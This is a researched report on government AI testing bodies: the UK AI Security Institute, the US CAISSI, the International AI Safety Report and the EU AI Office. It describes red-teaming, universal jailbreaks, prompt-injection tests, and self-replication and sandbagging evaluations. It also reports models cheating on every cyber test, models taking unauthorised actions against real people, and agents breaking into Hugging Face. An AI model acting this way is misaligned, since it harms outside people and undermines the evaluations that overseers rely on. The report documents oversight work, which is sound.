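The institute gives some of its money to outside researchers. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants, and new partners brought the project's total funding to £27 million (about $36 million), close to what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025. An earlier programme gave 20 applicants up to £200,000 each for work on AI's wider effects on society.

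### How it tests a model

The large AI companies have voluntary agreements to give the AI Security Institute access to models before release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes several kinds of test. Some are sets of questions or short tasks that a computer marks. Others require longer work, such as planning a laboratory experiment, or place the model in a simulated computer network to measure how far it gets. The institute also runs trials in which some people have a model's help and others have only the internet. It normally repeats each automated task ten times, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

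In red-teaming, a separate exercise, experts pose as attackers and try to make the model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the weaknesses it finds and then report back. In spring 2026 the team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot.

For its first two years, the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It still keeps a lot private. It has a good reason to keep the most dangerous test tasks secret, since they could help someone misuse a model, but secrecy also makes its numbers harder to check than METR's chart. The institute can measure what a model does, but the companies don't tell its researchers how they trained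 their models, so it has much less information than METR had at Anthropic to explain why models are improving.

Such tests carry a risk of their own. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, models in the institute's cybersecurity tests took unauthorised actions against real people outside the tests, though without causing real-world harm.

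### Two years of measurements

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 models. These are some of its main results:

| Test | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks for someone with under a year's experience | under 9% completed (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | under 5% completed (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with people with PhDs | 40% below (2022) | 60% above |
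| Simplified steps towards self-replication | under 5% completed (early 2023) | over 60% |

The PhD holders scored only 38% on the biology questions, so a model that does 60% better still scores only about 61%. A trial in which non-experts wrote plans for a difficult laboratory procedure is more worrying. Those with access to a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the group with a model would have.

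Completing an experiment takes more than a plan. The institute reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they use an AI model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is by itself weak evidence that using the model more helps, because more careful or determined people may also ask more questions.

The institute found that every system it tested had a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past the model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. But jailbreaking had become harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, and over seven hours for another released six months later. This compares only two models, in the area that companies defend best, and basic, widely known techniques still worked on other models. More capable models were hardly any more resistant to attack.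 Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, which suggests that protection depends mostly on how much work a company puts into it. Protections matter least for models with downloadable weights, because users can easily remove them.

Self-replication means that a model copies itself to other computers without anyone asking it to. The institute tests simplified versions of the separate skills this would take, such as obtaining computing power. Models did best at the early steps and struggled to install and maintain a copy. The institute had seen no model try to self-replicate spontaneously. Some models could deliberately underperform in a test when told to, but the institute had found none doing so unprompted. It may have missed cases, because its methods for detecting deliberate underperformance became less accurate on a harder, more realistic task.

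The institute also applied METR's time-horizon method to its cybersecurity tasks, using experts' estimates of how long the tasks take people. The 50% horizon had been doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This agrees quite well with METR's figures, but the institute has published two reasons for caution. Allowing models more computing power during a test changes both their measured ability and how fast the best models seem to improve, so bigger test budgets could account for some of an apparent acceleration. The institute also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

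### The Mythos evaluation

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public because the model might find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Calling the model too dangerous to release also advertised its power, so someone other than Anthropic clearly needed to test its abilities. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, and it published its results six days after the announcement.

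The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, but Mythos completed them 73% of the time.

These tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack may involve dozens of steps across many machines. The institute had therefore built simulated networks, or cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between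 about 7% and 65%. The average number of steps is better evidence that Mythos was ahead, because it also includes progress made in the failed attempts.

Mythos could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment. The institute warned against taking this as reassurance, because the model had got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers. It also cautioned that the successes came on ranges with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that the testers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The results showed that Mythos could attack small, weakly protected company networks once it was inside them, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones.

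The evaluation was widely used, but readers interpreted it differently. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* treated it as a warning. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, thought the question was still open because of the doubt about well-defended systems. Security experts cited the evaluation, and *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explained its value to businesses: the institute had been running cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with older models on equal terms. The institute itself advised organisations to take routine precautions by installing security updates, controlling who has access to what, and keeping good logs.

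Within weeks of these results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the ranges. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck, but finishing "Cooling Tower" was new. The institute had predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

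### Losing and regaining access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. In June, the US government had imposed temporary export restrictions that stopped foreign users from accessing Mythos 5.

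Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

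Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The timing was awkward for Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week proposing that the institute take a leading role in AI safety. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official as saying that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's testing of GPT-6 Astra, unless the Americans had finished testing it before the British began.

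On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a summit where ministers and technology executives met King Charles. The evidence for a full return of access is weaker than the headline suggests, because the September reports were about OpenAI and Anthropic, while the one model Narayan named was Google's. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, so they did not have to specify what had been restored. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

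### Testing without the power to block

The institute has no regulatory power, so a company can release a model even after the institute reports a serious weakness in it. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and those models are on sale. Critics of voluntary testing want companies to face consequences. Stuart Harvey, head of the software company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, so that it wouldn't need the companies' permission. In the United States, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed mandatory reviews for the largest developers. Companies whose models failed would be ineligible for government contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.

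The British government also wants help from the companies its institute tests. The 2025 press release announcing the institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to look for uses of AI in public services. There is no sign that this softened any result, and the Mythos evaluation does not read like a favour to Anthropic or an attack on it. But the institute has reasons to avoid a quarrel with these companies, because it needs their permission and the government wants their help.

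The case for the present arrangement is mainly practical. The institute was testing unreleased models within months of being founded, without waiting for a law, and companies have let its red team probe their safeguards partly because they get free expert help. A British veto could only keep a model off the British market. The company could still release it everywhere else, and attackers abroad could use it against British targets.

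Harvey's condition would not have solved the problem with Mythos 5.1 either, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain. A legal right to test models sold there would give the institute a stronger position than it had in September, though a company might then have to choose between a British law and a request from the White House. Models with downloadable weights pose less difficulty because the institute can test them without asking anyone. In July 2026, the institute and its American counterpart jointly assessed one of these, China's Kimi K3, and found it behind the leading American models in cyber ability.

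The institute has no formal powers, but it can still change what the government does. On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and the institute's other director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their judgement that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, a belief they called "highly uncertain". They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham had the letter published the next day, set up a cabinet committee on AI and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

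Another cause was a cyberattack that had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said there was evidence that the attack was AI-assisted. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get the prime minister "truly exercised" about AI.

Burnham's response changes little about the institute's position. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and other countries will be able to draw on its expertise. Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage the risks, but for now he is only asking the companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help. The government plans to amend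 its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents. Officials could then learn of failures after they happen, but the amendment would not by itself give the institute a right to see a model before release.

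## The US government's AI testing centre

The American counterpart of the British institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency within the Commerce Department. It tests American companies' models before release, and Chinese models once they are available, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security. Like the British institute, it depends on the companies' cooperation, but it has far less money. In 2026 the White House took much closer control of it.

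### Three names in three years

The Biden administration set up the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its job was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and run a consortium of outside groups. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's main role as largely unchanged, since it would still test models, help write voluntary standards and act as the industry's contact in government.

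The centre's emphasis did change. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, objected that the centre now served industry first, whereas the old institute had also been meant to work with academics and civil society. But Oduro traced part of the problem to the Biden years, when a proposed working group on society and technology became one on safety and security. Harms such as discrimination were getting little attention even before Lutnick renamed the institute.

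The centre's latest name, CAISSI, almost certainly comes from Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which told the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" wherever the law allowed. The order's stated reason, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), was that the new term better captures the technology's promise and "rapidly advancing capabilities". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) still called the centre CAISI that day in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. News reports were using CAISSI by 12 October, so the name probably changed in the two weeks between.

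The change made little difference to the centre's work. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order for now defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, and the centre has not switched to studying only those. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly word for word the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

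### How the centre gets and tests models

The centre cannot require developers to provide their models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, according to the wiki EA Crux Project. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026) dates the agreements with those three companies to 5 May 2026. The centre then had agreements with the five main American developers.

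By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards, because testers can't find out whether a model is able to write attack code if it refuses to try. The centre is small, but it draws on specialists from the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies, and some of the testing happens in classified settings. As in Britain, this secrecy means that outsiders can check little of the work.

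The centre also develops new tests, partly with companies. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark built with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which were right about half the time; the best was right about 67% of the time. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had dangerous uses. Scale kept the questions private because models do better on tests whose contents have leaked into their training data.

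### The assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the centre's methods in detail. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on 16 June 2026. The centre ran it on its own cloud servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the model was working properly. It then compared GLM-5.2 with American models running without outer safeguards such as separate filters, though the models kept the refusals that developers had trained into them.

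| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacking flaws in the Chrome browser | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Capture-the-flag security puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
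| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

For ExploitBench, the centre gave each model 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, together with the patch that fixes each one. The model had to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it could. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reached across all the flaws, from crashing the program to running any code on the target.

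GLM-5.2 was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test SWE-Bench Verified, and 36 points behind on PortBench, which the centre wrote and keeps private, so Z.ai could not have trained its model on it. The gap may be wider on PortBench because Z.ai trained its model on the public test, deliberately or not, or only because PortBench is harder. Either way, the PortBench result makes Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 was close to the best American models at coding look much weaker.

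To combine all the tests into one score, the centre assumes that a model with ability *θ* succeeds at a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

METR uses the same kind of curve, but the centre infers difficulty from which models succeed rather than from how long people take. On the centre's charts, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of success. If one model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, a model 400 points lower solves about 9% of them, because its odds are 1 to 10 instead of even.

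By this measure, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The practical gap is smaller for criminal use, because an attacker can remove the refusals from a downloadable model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for similar work without the malicious wording.

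Z.ai had some good results. The centre tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a document or a calendar entry. None of them worked on GLM-5.2, which held out longer than other Chinese models against attacks the centre designed for it. The centre has instructions to look for faults in adversaries' systems, so its willingness to publish these results is a good sign.

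### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April 2026 upset the administration's hands-off approach to AI. In early June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary process for testing the cyber abilities of new models. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the main steps:

1. National security agencies develop classified benchmarks of cyber ability.
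2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers who take part give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before anyone else.
4. "Trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get the models next, ahead of the public.

The order does not publicly define a covered model or explain how a company becomes a trusted partner. It also left the centre's position unclear. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials, but not the centre, in its section on AI threats.

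Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had pushed for testing to give more weight to security. Their case was reasonable, because details of how well a model attacks computer networks could help attackers as well as defenders. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, feared that overzealous testing by any agency would slow the release of new models. OpenAI wanted a stronger centre with more resources. It may value the centre's expertise, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer civilian testers it knows to security officials who might delay a product.

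CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that an official confirmed on 3 August that the White House had finished the testing framework required by the order and would discuss it with companies the next day. The official gave no details of the framework. The White House still hadn't published it on 10 September (CBS News, 2026). The companies therefore know more than the public about what the government will test, and outsiders cannot judge whether a model has passed a demanding test.

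### Money, directors and the White House

The centre has a small budget, about $10 million a year. It also has no permanent basis in law, so a president or commerce secretary can change its name, leadership and priorities without asking Congress.

In April 2026 the White House made Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, resign as the centre's director after four days. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The next director left after a few months, and the head of NIST has also done the job since then. In May the White House told the centre to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while officials finished the executive order.

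By October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that they were to answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The department had already agreed to share control about six months earlier, when Lutnick invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre.

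On 8 November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Neither news story gives an example of the White House changing a test result, but informal reporting would make such interference hard to detect because no published rule specifies who may see or overrule a finding.

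Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objected to treating model safety mainly as a national security matter because this favours secrecy and pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what government testers were for if companies set up their own evaluations and hired outsiders to check them. The companies had promised to do both in a voluntary accord that several of their leaders signed at the White House on 29 September (Indian Defense News, *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand*, 2026). The administration has not said how it will check that they keep this promise. It evidently still sees some value in government testing, because it wanted American authorities to examine new models before the British did.

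### Whether the centre stopped publishing

The Associated Press also reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", which is partly right. In June, Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop releasing model assessments while they implemented the executive order, and in August members of Congress began asking why reports had stopped.

But the centre still published some assessments. CAISI (2026) released its report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. On "The Last Ones", the British institute's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The centre published a third assessment,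 of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on 17 September, and put that model about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

All three reports are about Chinese models and include American ones only for comparison. The June instruction seems either to have lapsed within weeks or to have allowed reports on foreign rivals. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the centre about how far behind China is, but very little about whether an American model is safe to release.

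On 24 November, about two weeks after the Associated Press story, the centre published draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. "Uplift" means how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it. So the centre is again publishing methods for testing models, which are less sensitive than the results for a particular company's product.

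### Proposals for outside checks

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch a technical mistake. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed two changes to this process. One is for the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, though less than creating a new body.

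These research centres work under contract to the Defense Department, so they would be better at finding errors in a benchmark than at resisting government pressure. Their assessments could also remain classified.

Under the second proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, then publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Early access to a powerful model can help a company find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. If the criteria were public, a hospital group or power company that the government turned down could at least see which requirement it had not met.

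## The International AI Safety Report and other governments' bodies

The International AI Safety Report regularly reviews the published evidence on what AI can do, what risks it creates and how well protections work. It relies on tests run by others, including METR and the British institute, and advises governments, most of which have nobody who could assess the results for them, on how far to trust those results.

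### Who writes the report

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 asked for the report, and Britain commissions it. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the main prize in computing. The UK AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. The second followed on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

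*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists an advisory panel with one member nominated by each of 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). Australia's representative was a research director at the national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025).

In the process Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe, a team of just over 30 people writes the drafts and specialists comment on each part. The whole text then goes to the panel, a group of senior academics, companies and civil society organisations. The panel gives only technical feedback and the writers decide what to do with it, so governments choose some of the reviewers but cannot change a conclusion. Governments have more power over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line.

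The report makes no policy recommendations, and the panel endorses none. This probably makes such a broad panel possible, since China, Saudi Arabia and the EU would struggle to agree on how to regulate AI. Bengio keeps his own strong views separate from the report. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he argued as a researcher, not as chair, that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI.

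The choice of subjects still affects which problems governments hear about. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 report to risks from the most capable models. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered, and left them to other reviews, including one by a new UN panel. Researchers in AI ethics study most of the dropped subjects.

### How it handles disagreement

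The report's writers and advisers have different views about AI. The writers include Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a normal technology, and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies how AI might speed up its own development. When experts disagree, the report describes the main positions and looks for the assumption that divides them. For instance, some economists expect new jobs to replace those lost to AI, while others expect large falls in wages and employment. Bengio and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people.

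The International AI Safety Report occasionally puts numbers on a disagreement. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments. Most judgements in the report have no number. In the chapter on cyberattacks, for example, some effects of AI are described as "likely" and others as "very likely" without percentages, which makes these judgements hard to score later.

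### The February 2026 conclusions

| Subject | Main conclusion | How sure the writers were |
|---|---|---|
| Present abilities | Models match experts on many exams but fail at some simple tasks | Sure of the scores, much less sure what they mean for real work |
| Progress to 2030 | It could stall, slow down, continue or speed up | They call all four plausible, with little agreement on which is likeliest |
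| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI | Sure that they use it, unsure whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological weapons | Several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices | Unsure how far the need for materials and laboratory skill still stops people |
| Loss of control | Current models lack the necessary abilities but are improving | Fairly sure about current models; experts disagree widely about later ones |
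| Jobs | Studies in Denmark and the US found no effect on overall employment | Early evidence, with signs of harm to young workers in exposed jobs |
| Safeguards | They are improving, but users can still get round them | Sure that no single safeguard is enough |

The four possibilities for 2030 come from the OECD. In the slowest, AI still needs a lot of human help and makes things up. In the fastest, it matches or exceeds people at all mental work. This wide range accurately reflects how little anyone knew, but it gives a government almost no help in deciding what to prepare for first.

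Much of the report is about what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, but if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may happen before they act.

Despite the report's long list of reviewers, its chapter on future capabilities gives two inconsistent figures for how much the computing power used to train the largest models could grow by 2030. The first is 125-fold, and the second, a few pages later, is about 3,000-fold. Both seem to come from a growth rate of five times a year, applied over three years for the first figure (5³ = 125) and five years for the second (5⁵ = 3,125). The larger figure better fits the time that was left before 2030.

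### What a yearly review misses

The February edition uses evidence published before December 2025, and parts of it were out of date when it appeared. It puts the best models' 50% time horizon at just over two hours. METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours.

The forecasts may have become outdated even faster. Bengio and colleagues cite experts who gave AI a 50% chance of solving 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by 2030. According to *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026), the UN's scientific panel reported in July 2026 that FrontierMath scores had risen from 19% to 88% in a year. The two figures may not cover the same problems. If they do, AI passed the 75% mark about four years before 2030.

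Bengio's team knew that a yearly report was too slow, so they added two shorter updates. The first, published in October 2025 and introduced in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, covered capabilities. In January, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, had been new and their effects uncertain, but by October millions of people were using them every day. The second update, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, came out six weeks later and covered safeguards and risk management. It found that governments had made only a few sets of rules for general-purpose AI, mostly about transparency and risk assessment.

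The February edition covers both subjects again. It attributes more of the recent progress to techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, and it counts 12 companies that published or revised a safety framework in 2025. The updates gave governments some of the new evidence months earlier, though they did not reverse the first edition's conclusions.

The UN panel has 40 members, and its chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel laureate. Its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, covers seven subjects, from AI science to children's safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel can also work faster. In September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it published a separate report on the attack.

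That report shows how quickly the February conclusion on loss of control became outdated. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that loss of control would require three things together: a model with enough ability, a tendency to use it against people's wishes, and a setting that gave it the chance. They judged that current models lacked the ability. In September, Bengio said that all three had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

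The two statements are less contradictory than they sound, because the definition of loss of control had changed. In February, it meant that regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. The UN panel used the term for any situation in which people can't reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. People did eventually stop the Hugging Face attack, so it meets only the second definition.

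The report's warnings about measurement have held up much better than its statements about what AI cannot do. It warned that models increasingly detect tests and look for ways to cheat on them, and that test scores are a poor guide to performance on real work. The British institute's discovery of cheating in all its cyber tests and METR's findings at OpenAI support these warnings. A careful review is well suited to such conclusions, which depend on comparing many studies and don't change with each new model.

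The report also reaches people who will never read the individual studies. In September 2026 the Kenyan newspaper The Standard covered its presentation at Daystar University in an article titled *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. The article clearly explained fraud, deepfakes and cyberattacks, but it presented figures that were at least nine months old as current.

### The European AI Office

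The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal power to demand information from companies, which the British and American testers lack. It had about 125 staff in 2025, but many of them fund research or promote the use of AI, so the number who can examine a frontier model is much smaller.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models that pose "systemic risk". Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶, according to Bengio and colleagues.

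A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how a company can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

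The powers came into force in stages:

- From 2 August 2025, developers of new models had to follow the rules, but the Commission could not yet fine them.
- From 2 August 2026, the Commission could demand documents, evaluate models, order changes or a withdrawal from the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- From 2 August 2027, the rules also cover models that were already on sale before August 2025.

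These powers would have addressed some of the British institute's complaints, but they apply only to models that a company offers in the EU. A developer can still keep a model out of Europe, as Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of Britain. The right to evaluate a model is also of little use without people who know how to do it.

### National institutes and their network

Other governments have mostly added AI safety work to bodies they already had. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside a government technology agency, and South Korea put its institute in a state electronics laboratory. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. India announced an institute in January 2025 that spreads projects across universities and other partners. France linked several existing agencies without creating a new legal body. This approach is quick and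 cheap, but it makes these institutes hard to compare with the much larger British one.

Ten members founded an international network of these institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Neither India nor China was a founder. The members share methods and run joint tests, including one in ten languages. Tests in several languages are needed because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Swahili or Telugu. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, as Britain and the United States had already done with their institutes. The network has no power over its members or companies.

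The UN panel judged that institutions for independent testing worldwide are still "embryonic", according to *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* in The Indian Express. That seems fair, because outside Britain, the United States and perhaps China, it is hard to name a government body whose own tests have changed what people believe about a frontier model.

### China's coalition

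China's counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It has no staff, so its members do the research, but it gives foreign governments a point of contact.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the most active members, is state-backed and builds models as well as studying their dangers. Concordia AI, a small organisation in Beijing, advises companies and officials and explains Chinese safety work to foreigners. In 2025 the two published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, which sets limits that developers should not cross. It resembles the safety frameworks of American companies, and like them it is voluntary.

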